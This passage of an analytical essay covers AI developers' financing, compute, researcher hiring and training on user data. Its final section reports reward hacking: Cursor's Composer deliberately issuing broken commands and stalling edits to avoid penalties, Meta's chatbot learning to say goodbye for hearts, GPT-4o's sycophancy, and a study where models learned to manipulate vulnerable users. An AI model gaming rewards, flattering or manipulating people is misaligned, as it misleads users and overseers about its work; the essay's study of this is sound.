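Broadcom and Google took on this risk because they sell more chips if Anthropic can pay for them. Suppliers also invest in developers directly for the same reason. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to spend the $110 billion on Amazon's cloud. Before the November listing, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which all make or sell AI hardware or computing, arranged to buy $26 billion of Anthropic shares at the listing price. The purchase depended on the listing going through, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range at $70 to $78 as Roadshow Begins* (2026).

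A supplier can afford to pay more for a developer's shares than an ordinary investor can. If a chipmaker buys $1 billion of shares and the developer spends it all on chips that cost the chipmaker $400 million to make, the chipmaker has given up $400 million for shares priced at $1 billion. It also reports $1 billion of sales, which may raise its own share price. Critics call this circular financing because the chipmaker's own money funds part of the demand that seems to come from the developer's success.

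Supplier financing is small compared with the spending it supports at Anthropic. Amazon's $25 billion would cover less than a quarter of what Anthropic owes Amazon, and the $26 billion from the seven suppliers is about 3% of all the commitments. Circular financing can help a developer start a large contract, but the rest of the money has to come from customers, other investors or lenders.

Suppliers that invest in a developer have a large stake in how it does. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range*, reports that Amazon and Google stood to own over a quarter of Anthropic between them. They have little formal control because, according to Anthropic, its business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. They have more influence as suppliers. Forlini quotes Anthropic's warning that the cloud companies, which also build AI products, could "prioritize their own compute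 needs".

The arrangement also concentrates the damage if growth stops. If Anthropic couldn't pay its leases, Broadcom could owe lenders up to $29 billion while losing a major customer, and any Anthropic shares it held would be worth less. Amazon would be in a similar position, because Anthropic's minimum payments made up about 19% of Amazon's cloud order backlog in September.

These links could also spread financial trouble from one company to another. If another large developer failed to pay for its chips, the suppliers and lenders who lost money might have less to advance to Anthropic. Anthropic could then lose access to capital even if its own customers stayed.

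### Does more revenue always mean more compute?

If revenue alone determined compute, the developers with the highest sales would have the most chips. Epoch AI has estimated how many chips developers had at the end of 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's widely used H100. The estimates are rough, and each developer's share depends on how many of the chips sold worldwide were already running, probably between 12 and 16 million.

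| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of the world's working AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | 10–15% |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | At least 6% |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | 4–6% |
| Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs together | About half of what their parents own | About 15% |

More than half of the world's AI compute was therefore probably elsewhere, for example in cloud services, at smaller developers, or in the systems that choose what people see on social media.

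Anthropic had more compute relative to its revenue than OpenAI did. Its revenue in 2025 was 35% of OpenAI's, but its data centre capacity in gigawatts was about 70% of OpenAI's at the end of the year. The capacity figure comes from an internal OpenAI memo, so it is one company's guess about a rival. Anthropic's revenue was also growing so fast that the total for the year understates how large the business was by December. Still, investors had evidently paid for capacity that Anthropic's revenue did not yet cover.

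Google and Meta depart much further from the rule. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute and Meta about a tenth, which was more than OpenAI rented in total. Advertising paid for most of this, so Meta could buy enormous amounts of compute to catch up in frontier AI before it had many customers for its AI. But even Google has turned to outside capital. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions Google's plan to raise $80 billion to build AI capacity.

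Google's compute also depends partly on AI sales. The company says about half goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and serves Gemini to businesses. Anthropic is one of those outside customers, and its minimum payments to Google average about $16.5 billion a year. Some of what people pay for Claude therefore helps fund data centres for Google, which owns DeepMind, one of Anthropic's main competitors.

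More money also doesn't immediately produce more chips. Epoch AI attributes a rise of about 30% in chip rental prices in early 2026 largely to buying by Anthropic and OpenAI. For now, the two companies can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its output. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Past that point, they could grow only as fast as the world could make chips and build data centres, however much investors were willing to provide.

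xAI shows that plenty of chips and capital are not enough either. It had built two very large data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. In May 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which had about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic agreed to pay $15 billion a year, more than twice its whole cloud bill for 2025.

xAI wasn't short of chips, since it went on training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2 and planned to expand the site to about 1.4 million H100 equivalents. Nor did it lack access to capital. SpaceX raised $75 billion in its own listing a month later. The likeliest explanation is that Anthropic had customers waiting and xAI did not have enough of them to make equally good use of the chips. SpaceX may also have wanted to show new investors some steady income.

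xAI had been able to build Colossus without much revenue from AI, but it was Anthropic's revenue that decided who used it. This may be the clearest way in which customers affect the distribution of compute, because it works even when somebody else has paid for the chips. It can also be reversed quickly. SpaceX can end the May agreements on 90 days' notice, so if Grok became popular enough, Anthropic would have to find the capacity elsewhere.

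## Does commercial success bring in the best researchers?

Experienced researchers are harder to get than chips, because relatively few people know how to train a frontier model and most of them already work for one of the companies that want to hire them. Strong sales help a developer attract and keep these researchers, mainly by raising the value of its shares. But Anthropic was already hiring staff away from OpenAI and Google DeepMind when OpenAI and Google earned far more than it did, and Google has since lost some of its best-known researchers despite its wealth.

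### Salaries and shares

Anthropic's staff cost it more than $100,000 per person per month, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). That presumably includes shares as well as salaries. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* puts headcount at roughly 5,000 in June 2026, without giving a source. If both numbers are about right, Anthropic spends $500 million a month on staff, or about 15% of what it spent on compute in the third quarter.

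Anthropic appears to pay its staff mostly in shares, though its accounts allow only a rough estimate. In the third quarter, share-based pay and charitable contributions accounted for the $3.1 billion gap between its adjusted operating profit and its operating loss. According to Sacra, about $2 billion of that was for matching donations. That leaves up to $1.1 billion for share-based pay, or a little over $70,000 a month for each of 5,000 employees.

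OpenAI publishes no accounts that allow the same estimate. *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (Pasricha) reports that OpenAI had 770 employees in late 2023 and Anthropic had 300. According to Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by roughly 97% a year and Anthropic's by 152% (cited in Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

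If a company grows, the shares it has given its staff become worth more at no further cost to the company. Anthropic's share price rose about 4.5-fold between its funding rounds of September 2025 and May 2026, by an estimate that ignores any shares issued outside those rounds. If a researcher was promised $1 million of shares in September, those shares would have been worth about $4.5 million by June. Technology companies usually hand over these shares in stages over several years, and people who leave early lose the shares they haven't yet received. A rival trying to hire that researcher in June might therefore have had to offer several times what Anthropic originally did.

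New recruits can't expect the same gain. Anthropic's listing valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so another 4.5-fold rise would take it to almost $7 trillion.

Shares in a private company are also hard to turn into cash. In February 2026 Anthropic arranged for investors to buy some from current and former employees at a valuation of about $350 billion. The sale was to total $5 billion to $6 billion, depending on how many people took part, according to TechBriefly (2026). Investors wanted the full $6 billion but got less because employees held on to their shares ahead of the listing, according to a Bloomberg report reposted in Ben's Bites' *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation*. Employees who waited gained on paper, since shares worth $1 million at the February price were worth about $2.4 million at the May price.

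A sale like this lets staff buy a house without changing jobs, but it may also make some of them rich enough to leave.

Revenue also pays for the compute that researchers use. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent up to $1.3 million on research compute per employee, counting those who do no research, or about twice what it paid them. As Tadepalli points out, researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work, so a developer with few chips may struggle to recruit even if it pays well.

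### Meta's recruitment drive

In 2025 Meta had few paying customers for its AI, but it could offer researchers both money and chips. That summer its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began recruiting for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He often made offers personally to people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. Epoch AI describes "enormous compensation packages" and a promise of "industry-leading levels of compute". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

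Amodei refused to match Meta's offers. He said it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached.

The money did bring people in. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025*, an automatically compiled list of publicly reported moves, shows a burst of arrivals at Meta in June and July 2025, including all three people in OpenAI's Zurich office. In 2026, more of the moves were to OpenAI and Anthropic. But Meta kept hiring from DeepMind, and 21% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Meta.

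Meta was worse at keeping people than OpenAI or Anthropic. In 2025 it hired three people in research and advanced engineering for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Anthropic hired 22.

The new staff also didn't quickly put Meta in the lead. In May 2026, almost a year after the hiring drive, Epoch AI still described Meta as "spending big to try to catch up". A year is not long for a new team to plan, train and release a model, and Meta started from behind. It also used roughly half of its chips for other work. Meta's experience is therefore decent evidence that money can't buy the lead within a year, but weaker evidence about what money can do over three or four.

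### What the figures on staff moves can show

Anthropic was hiring successfully before it led in revenue. In 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1 (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's revenue in the first half of that year was only $1.2 billion. Its sales at the time can hardly have attracted recruits, although they may have expected its shares to rise.

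Company size may explain some of the imbalance. OpenAI had about 2.6 times as many staff as Anthropic in late 2023, so if people at both companies had been equally likely to switch, about 2.6 would have moved to Anthropic for each one who moved to OpenAI. The actual ratio was 8 to 1, so size leaves much of the imbalance unexplained.

SignalFire's retention figures are weaker evidence. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Anthropic had only 85 employees at the start of 2023, so its lead over DeepMind amounts to about two people. Fortune also mentions strict noncompete agreements, which can stop people who want to join a rival from doing so.

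Zeki's data is more recent and covers 20,900 people at ten companies. Its ratios of hires to leavers favour fast-growing companies, because a company that doubles its staff will have many hires for each leaver even if people leave at an ordinary rate. As a rough correction, if OpenAI and Anthropic both grew at their average rates in 2025, OpenAI lost about 21 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and Anthropic lost about 7. This gap is still large, but smaller than the gap between the uncorrected ratios of 22 and 5.7.

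In spring 2023, DeepMind was hiring about 12 people for every one who left. By the summer of 2026, that had fallen to 2. A quarter of those who left in the last year went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. In June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Gemini, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic.

Current and former staff told Nolan that the departures were driven by cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, low morale, and frustration with Google's position in the race. Some also disliked that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research and put more staff to work on Gemini. One former engineer complained that people who had joined a research lab "were asked to build products for Google". So pursuing revenue can itself drive researchers away.

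Zeki also reports that specialists in language models and multimodal systems made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind and 15.6% of those who joined, and concludes that DeepMind had a net loss of language model specialists. These shares don't establish a net loss, because the two groups differ in size. If two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind gained about 31 specialists in these fields for every 19 it lost.

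These figures can't isolate the effect of commercial success. As Anthropic's sales grew, its shares rose, it got more chips, and well-known researchers joined and attracted others. Two of Jumper's colleagues from AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, followed him to Anthropic soon after. They may have come for the shares, the chips, Jumper or the company's aims, and a count of moves would be the same in each case. Every researcher also counts equally in the data, so it can't show which companies hired the best ones.

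### Leaving over safety

Some researchers have changed employers because of how a company behaved. Anthropic began this way in 2021, when Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, partly over disagreements about safety. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems more capable than people, resigned in May 2024. He said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products, and he joined Anthropic the same month.

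John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as intended. He said OpenAI had supported such work. He left Anthropic about six months later.

Cases like Leike's support the view that a reputation for safety helps a developer recruit. A developer with that reputation can hire people who would turn down its rivals at any salary, and it may not need to match every offer its staff receive. Amodei said that employees were staying even though he wouldn't match Meta's pay.

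It is harder to say how many people this affects. Safety isn't among the reasons that DeepMind's staff gave Nolan, and Meta, which has no particular reputation for it, attracted almost as many of the people who left DeepMind as Anthropic did. From these cases, I think safety matters a great deal to some researchers, particularly those who work on it, but pay and prospects matter more to most.

### Can chips replace researchers?

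If AI systems can do research, a developer that can't hire enough people can buy more compute to run AI systems instead. Revenue would then matter more, because developers can buy chips more reliably than they can hire talented researchers.

Anthropic already relies heavily on its own models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. By September, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by the company's own measure, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

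One Anthropic experiment allows a direct comparison of the costs of human researchers and AI agents. Both worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the performance of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. At $100,000 per person per month, the two researchers would have cost about $46,000.

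But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Another of Anthropic's tests shows why people's choices matter. Anthropic asked models what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's next step 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been a good one, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

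METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the combined effect on the company's progress and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli's argument that compute deserves much of the credit is based on the wider budget for experiments.

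METR saw nothing that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version. Anthropic itself has said that human review of code has become a bottleneck.

Employers are still competing for people. According to SignalFire (2026), research engineers' share of engineering roles has grown by 28% since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and the share of AI and machine-learning engineers has grown by 39%.

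The formula that Tadepalli borrows from Greenblatt helps explain this. If research labour fell by a tenth, research compute would have to rise by about 14% to keep progress at the same speed. For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, the extra compute would have cost up to $900 million. A tenth of its other research costs, mostly staff, came to about $320 million, so keeping the staff would have been cheaper even at double the pay. But replacing some staff with AI agents may be much cheaper than making up for their loss with extra experiments.

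AI may raise pay for people with unusually good judgement. At $1.3 million of research compute per employee every six months, a team of 100 uses $130 million. Someone who could make that compute 10% more productive by choosing better experiments would be worth $13 million over that period, and more as the compute budget grows.

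## How is users' data used to improve models?

Everyone who uses a model, including free users, leaves a record of what they wanted and often of whether they got it. Developers can train the next version on that record, build tests from it, or study it to decide which products to make.

Users generate far more data than any developer could use directly. If each of ChatGPT's roughly 1.1 billion free users had thirty short conversations a month, they would produce about 80 trillion tokens. Much of that would be repetitive, wrong or private, so most of the work is selecting the parts worth learning from.

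### What developers record

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store code, has published a list of the data it may collect from users of Copilot, its coding assistant. The list includes what they type, which suggestions they accept or change, the code around the cursor, the names and layout of their files, and their ratings. Chatbots and agents produce similar records.

| Usage data | Example | What the developer can learn |
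|---|---|---|
| Conversation text | A student asks for the same explanation three times | What people want and where answers fail |
| Ratings | A user presses thumbs-down | Whether one person liked one answer |
| Edits and retries | A lawyer rewrites a clause that the model drafted | What a better answer looks like (a retry reveals only that the first one disappointed) |
| Accepted code | A programmer keeps a suggested line | Whether the suggestion fitted the program |
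| Records of agents' work | An agent runs six commands and then a test fails | Which step went wrong |

Ratings are easy to interpret but rare. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that people who used Meta's chatbot put a heart on only about one message in a thousand. A coding tool gets feedback on every suggestion, because the programmer either accepts it or doesn't. A user's edit is even more useful, because it contains the right answer, or at least one the user found acceptable.

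### How a record becomes training

Developers first train a model on a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two later steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal answers written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can draw on usage data in both steps.

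In *Echo*, a project at the Chinese company Tencent, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on what programmers did after seeing its suggestions, using their edits as examples to imitate. Each time the model is asked for code at the cursor, the system records the text just before and after the gap. Once the programmer opens another file or changes that surrounding text, the system treats whatever fills the gap as the right answer, whether the programmer accepted the suggestion, corrected it, or ignored it and typed something else.

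The code in the gap is often much longer than a useful suggestion, so a second language model cuts it down to the next logical piece, such as a single line. Further checks remove faulty code, passwords and personal information. The researchers also remove some trivial completions, such as closing brackets, which the completion model already gets right. They keep some cases where the model should suggest nothing. The model then learns to predict the remaining completions from the surrounding code.

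Tencent's programmers made about 2.7 million requests a day, but the main training set had only 50,000 examples. Over five months, the share of suggestions they accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The model's share of all the code written rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%, which suggests it was making fewer or shorter suggestions. These figures compare different months, so changes in the product or in the programmers' work may have contributed. But users outside the company also accepted more of the new model's suggestions, 37.6% compared with 25.0% for a version trained without this data.

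Ratings need another method, because a thumbs-down doesn't contain a better answer. Developers use ratings to train a reward model, which is a separate model that predicts how much people will like an answer. When people have chosen between pairs of answers, the usual approach is to give each answer a score *r* and adjust the scores until this formula fits the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

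If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will choose each half the time. An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher about 88%.

Developers can also train models on ratings of single messages. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples from Meta's chatbot to predict whether a message would get a heart. Because hearts are rare, the researchers raised their share of the training data to 10%. Meta's language model then wrote four answers to each prompt. The reward model scored them, alongside two others for helpfulness and safety, and training made the highest-scoring answer more likely. Users never had to see most of these answers, so a small number of real ratings could guide a lot of training.

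Developers can also turn usage data into tests. They take a request that the model handled badly, remove the personal details, write down what a correct answer must contain, and try every later model on it. The test has to stay out of the training data, or the model may memorise the answer. A reward model can also serve as a test. Across ten versions of Meta's model, the average predicted score on the same 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. Meta could therefore reject a version that users would like less before releasing it.

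Developers also study usage to decide what to build, which is different from training models on it. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51% of American conversations concerned elections or voting, and only about one in 10,000 included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Such findings can help Anthropic decide which safeguards it needs, but they don't change any model's parameters.

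### Cursor's measurements

The maker of the code editor Cursor has published the clearest figures on training from live use. It buys models from frontier developers but also trains two of its own on users' behaviour. The first, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain.

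Cursor wanted Tab to stay silent when it was likely to be wrong. In a simplified version of its method, the model gets a reward of 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and 0 when it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, so the model should show it. At a 10% chance, the average reward is -0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. The actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and for later suggestions elsewhere in the code.

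This kind of training needs fresh data because, after an update, old records describe suggestions that the new model might not make. Cursor therefore releases the updated model to users, collects their reactions and trains again, in a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours. In the same September 2025 post, Jackson and colleagues wrote that most other developers trained models using fixed datasets or paid raters and released new ones every few months.

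The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. If the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and programmers would still accept about 30, but they would reject 49 instead of 70. Tab learned from users' reactions when not to make a suggestion, which makes the editor less distracting, but there is little sign that it learned to write more code that people wanted.

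In March 2026 Cursor described using the same approach for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. In each round, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor collects billions of tokens of usage data, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it. A round takes about five hours. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

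Composer's gains are much smaller than Tab's. Composer had already learned from simulated coding tasks, so it may have had less room to improve. Its reward is also noisier. A programmer judges a Tab suggestion within seconds, but an agent may make dozens of changes before the user responds, so it is hard to tell which change caused a complaint.

### What developers are allowed to use

OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub now have similar rules. They may train on individual users' data unless those users opt out, and they don't train on business customers' data by default.

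Data sharing for model training is on by default for ChatGPT's free plan and its paid Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Users can turn it off, but only for new conversations, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI doesn't train on temporary chats, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. It deletes ordinary chats within 30 days of a user's request, unless it has already separated them from the user's identity or must keep them for legal or security reasons.

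Until 2025, Anthropic had a stricter policy and trained on consumers' conversations only if they had explicitly agreed. That August, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that the company would ask users of the Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. Existing users had until October 8 to answer, and after that they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic keeps conversations for five years if the user agrees and for 30 days if the user refuses.

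Anthropic presented this change to its terms as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic may use the data unless the user disables the setting. Both descriptions are fair. Anthropic asked everyone, but a person who accepted the new terms without changing the setting agreed to let it train on new and resumed conversations and keep each of them for five years.

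According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), the company may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that detect misuse, whatever the user chose about training. When a user rates a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. It doesn't train on incognito chats, or on files in connected services such as Google Drive unless someone copies their contents into the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the company added details in July 2026 about the data it receives when Claude works in other apps, but users kept control over training.

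Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has trained models on data from Copilot's individual plans unless users opt out. It had already trained models on Microsoft employees' data and reported that programmers accepted more suggestions in several programming languages, but it did not say how many more.

Business customers who keep their data out of training may still have to let the developer store it. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping requests to its most capable models for 30 days, including those from organisations it had previously guaranteed no storage. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some attacks consist of hundreds of slightly different requests, and a program that checks each request separately and then discards it can't detect the pattern.

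Many banks and other regulated companies found this hard to accept, and Mowshowitz listed the policy among possible reasons for Anthropic's slower growth that summer. In August OpenAI previewed a system meant to spot such patterns without storing customers' data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a way for businesses to keep the records in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's software checks them for misuse. Anthropic had worked on it with more than 100 customers, so it was probably under way before OpenAI's preview. Businesses could use it by late November, according to Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026).

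Anthropic also said that it had never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission and never would. The dispute was about storing data for security, but it shows how much control large customers can demand over their data.

### The best customers may supply the least data

Under these rules, revenue and training data often come from different users. For example, Anthropic does not by default train on data from a bank that spends $1 million a month on its API, but it may train on thirty conversations a month from a student on the free plan.

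The mismatch between who supplies revenue and who supplies training data is probably larger at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Metered use brings in about four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue. Subscriptions bring in the rest, but they include business seats, whose data is also excluded from training by default. The people whose conversations Anthropic may train on therefore supply less than about a fifth of its revenue, not counting what individuals pay for extra use. Consumers bring in about half of OpenAI's revenue, and its much larger group of free users also supplies conversations.

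Consumer conversations could also be a poor guide to what the most valuable customers need, because a hospital's billing department or a law firm may spend heavily on tasks that rarely come up in personal accounts. Coding is an exception, because many programmers use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through Pro and Max accounts, and the consumer terms cover those sessions. Even an unprofitable subscriber can therefore provide useful data. The heavy user in the earlier example could supply 21 long records of an agent at work each month for a net cost of $11.

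Developers also lose data when they sell through another company. GitHub says it may share Copilot data with Microsoft but won't share it with outside model providers. If a programmer uses an outside developer's model in Copilot, that developer may earn money from the request, but GitHub keeps the record of what the programmer did with the answer.

OpenAI offers eligible organisations up to 1 million free API tokens a day on its larger models and 10 million on smaller ones if they let it train on that traffic, according to its *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. At the list prices of Anthropic's Opus 5.5, a million tokens a day would be worth $120 to $600 a month, depending on how many were output tokens. This is at most a rough guide to what the data is worth, because the tokens cost OpenAI much less than that to provide and the offer may also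 be meant to attract new customers. Customers on the Enterprise plan or with a no-storage agreement can't take part.

Businesses can help a developer improve without giving it training data. They complain to its sales staff, report faults and ask for features, as the 100 companies that worked on Anthropic's storage system did.

### When users reward the wrong thing

A user's approval is only a rough sign of a good answer, and reinforcement learning tends to exploit the difference between approval and quality. To measure this directly, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much weight training gave to users' heart reactions, and randomly assigned users of Meta's chatbot to one of them.

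| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 messages | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

The heaviest weight on hearts produced 28% more of them but made the model less helpful. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly to users who weren't leaving, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The reward model also marked down some justified refusals and was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

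*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving chatbots already in public use, found similar problems with thumbs-up ratings. Users rarely rewarded a clarifying question, even when it led to a better answer, so a reward model based on their ratings scored long answers above short questions. Ratings also varied by type of conversation, so a reward model could score well by recognising romantic role-play, for example, without judging the quality of the answer. After a failed experiment, the team stopped using these reward models directly in reinforcement learning and kept them as one of several scores for ranking possible answers.

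Cursor's Composer model lost reward for bad edits but not for edits it never made, so it learned to put off risky changes by asking the user to clarify. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less, and corrected the reward. Composer also learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor threw out those examples and the model avoided a penalty.

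Cursor's engineers argue that this kind of cheating is harder to hide from real users than from a simulation, because people who need working software will complain. The argument is good for code, though a programmer may accept a quick fix that causes trouble months later. It is much weaker for advice or emotional support, where a person may never find out that an answer was bad and may prefer it to a good one.

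OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter people, agree with their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

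The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this probably made the model more agreeable and, together with changes to memory and newer data, weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the ratings, so Meta's experiment is better evidence of what approval does by itself. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that "including thumbs up data at all is risky".

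OpenAI's checks before release, like its training, relied too heavily on users' approval. Users in a small live test seemed to like the new model, and the company had no test for flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released it. It later added tests for flattery and said problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when users' ratings were good.

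A model trained on user feedback can also learn to treat some users worse than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on approval from simulated users, played by another language model, in settings such as therapy and booking travel. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this won approval. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

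Tests with simulated users can't show how often this manipulation happens in real products. But a developer that looked only at average ratings, or tested its model with typical users, could easily miss it. The researchers also tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out harmful answers. Both helped in some settings, but in others the manipulation became subtler.

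## Does having more users give a developer a lasting advantage in data?

Tencent and Cursor both improved their models by training on what users did. If a better model attracts more users, who then supply more data, the developer that starts with the most users could keep extending its lead. Economists call this a data network effect. If the effect were strong, the leader could stay ahead of a rival with better researchers, and customers would find it hard to change which developer leads. So far there is little sign of this effect among frontier developers, though the advantage may be larger for rare tasks and for agents than for ordinary chat.

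### How a lead in data could last

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) distinguishes two ways of learning from customers. In across-user learning, data from some customers improves the product for everyone, which helps the firm win new customers. For example, Google Maps predicts traffic better for all drivers when more of them use it. In within-user learning, the product improves only for the customer who supplied the data, which makes that customer more reluctant to leave. A thermostat that learns one household's habits is an example.

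In one model, an established firm and an entrant compete on price over many periods. A product's value to a customer is *s* + *f*(*N*), where *s* is its value without data and *f*(*N*) is the value added by learning from *N* past customers. The firm whose product offers more total value over all future periods wins, with later periods counting for less. An entrant with less data can therefore win if it would eventually learn more.

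Suppose data adds $10 per period to the value of the established product and can't add any more. The entrant's data adds nothing in the first period, $4 in the second, $8 in the third and $12 in each period after that. If each period counts 90% as much as the one before, the entrant's data is worth a weighted average of $9.76 per period, and the established firm keeps the market unless the entrant's product is worth at least 24 cents more per period for other reasons. If each period counts 95% as much, the average is $10.84 and the entrant wins. The entrant has to sell cheaply until it catches up, so it needs patient investors, which frontier developers have had.

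Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, reach a gloomier conclusion. In their model two firms take turns to invest in quality, and users move towards the better product. The cost of improving quality by *x* is:

cost = γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

*D* is the firm's share of users in the previous period, γ measures how hard it is to improve the product, and α measures how much user data helps. If γ is 1 and α is 0.5, a firm with 70% of users pays 0.20 to raise its quality by 0.5, and its rival with 30% pays 0.30. The larger firm can afford to improve more, which brings it more users and lowers its costs further.

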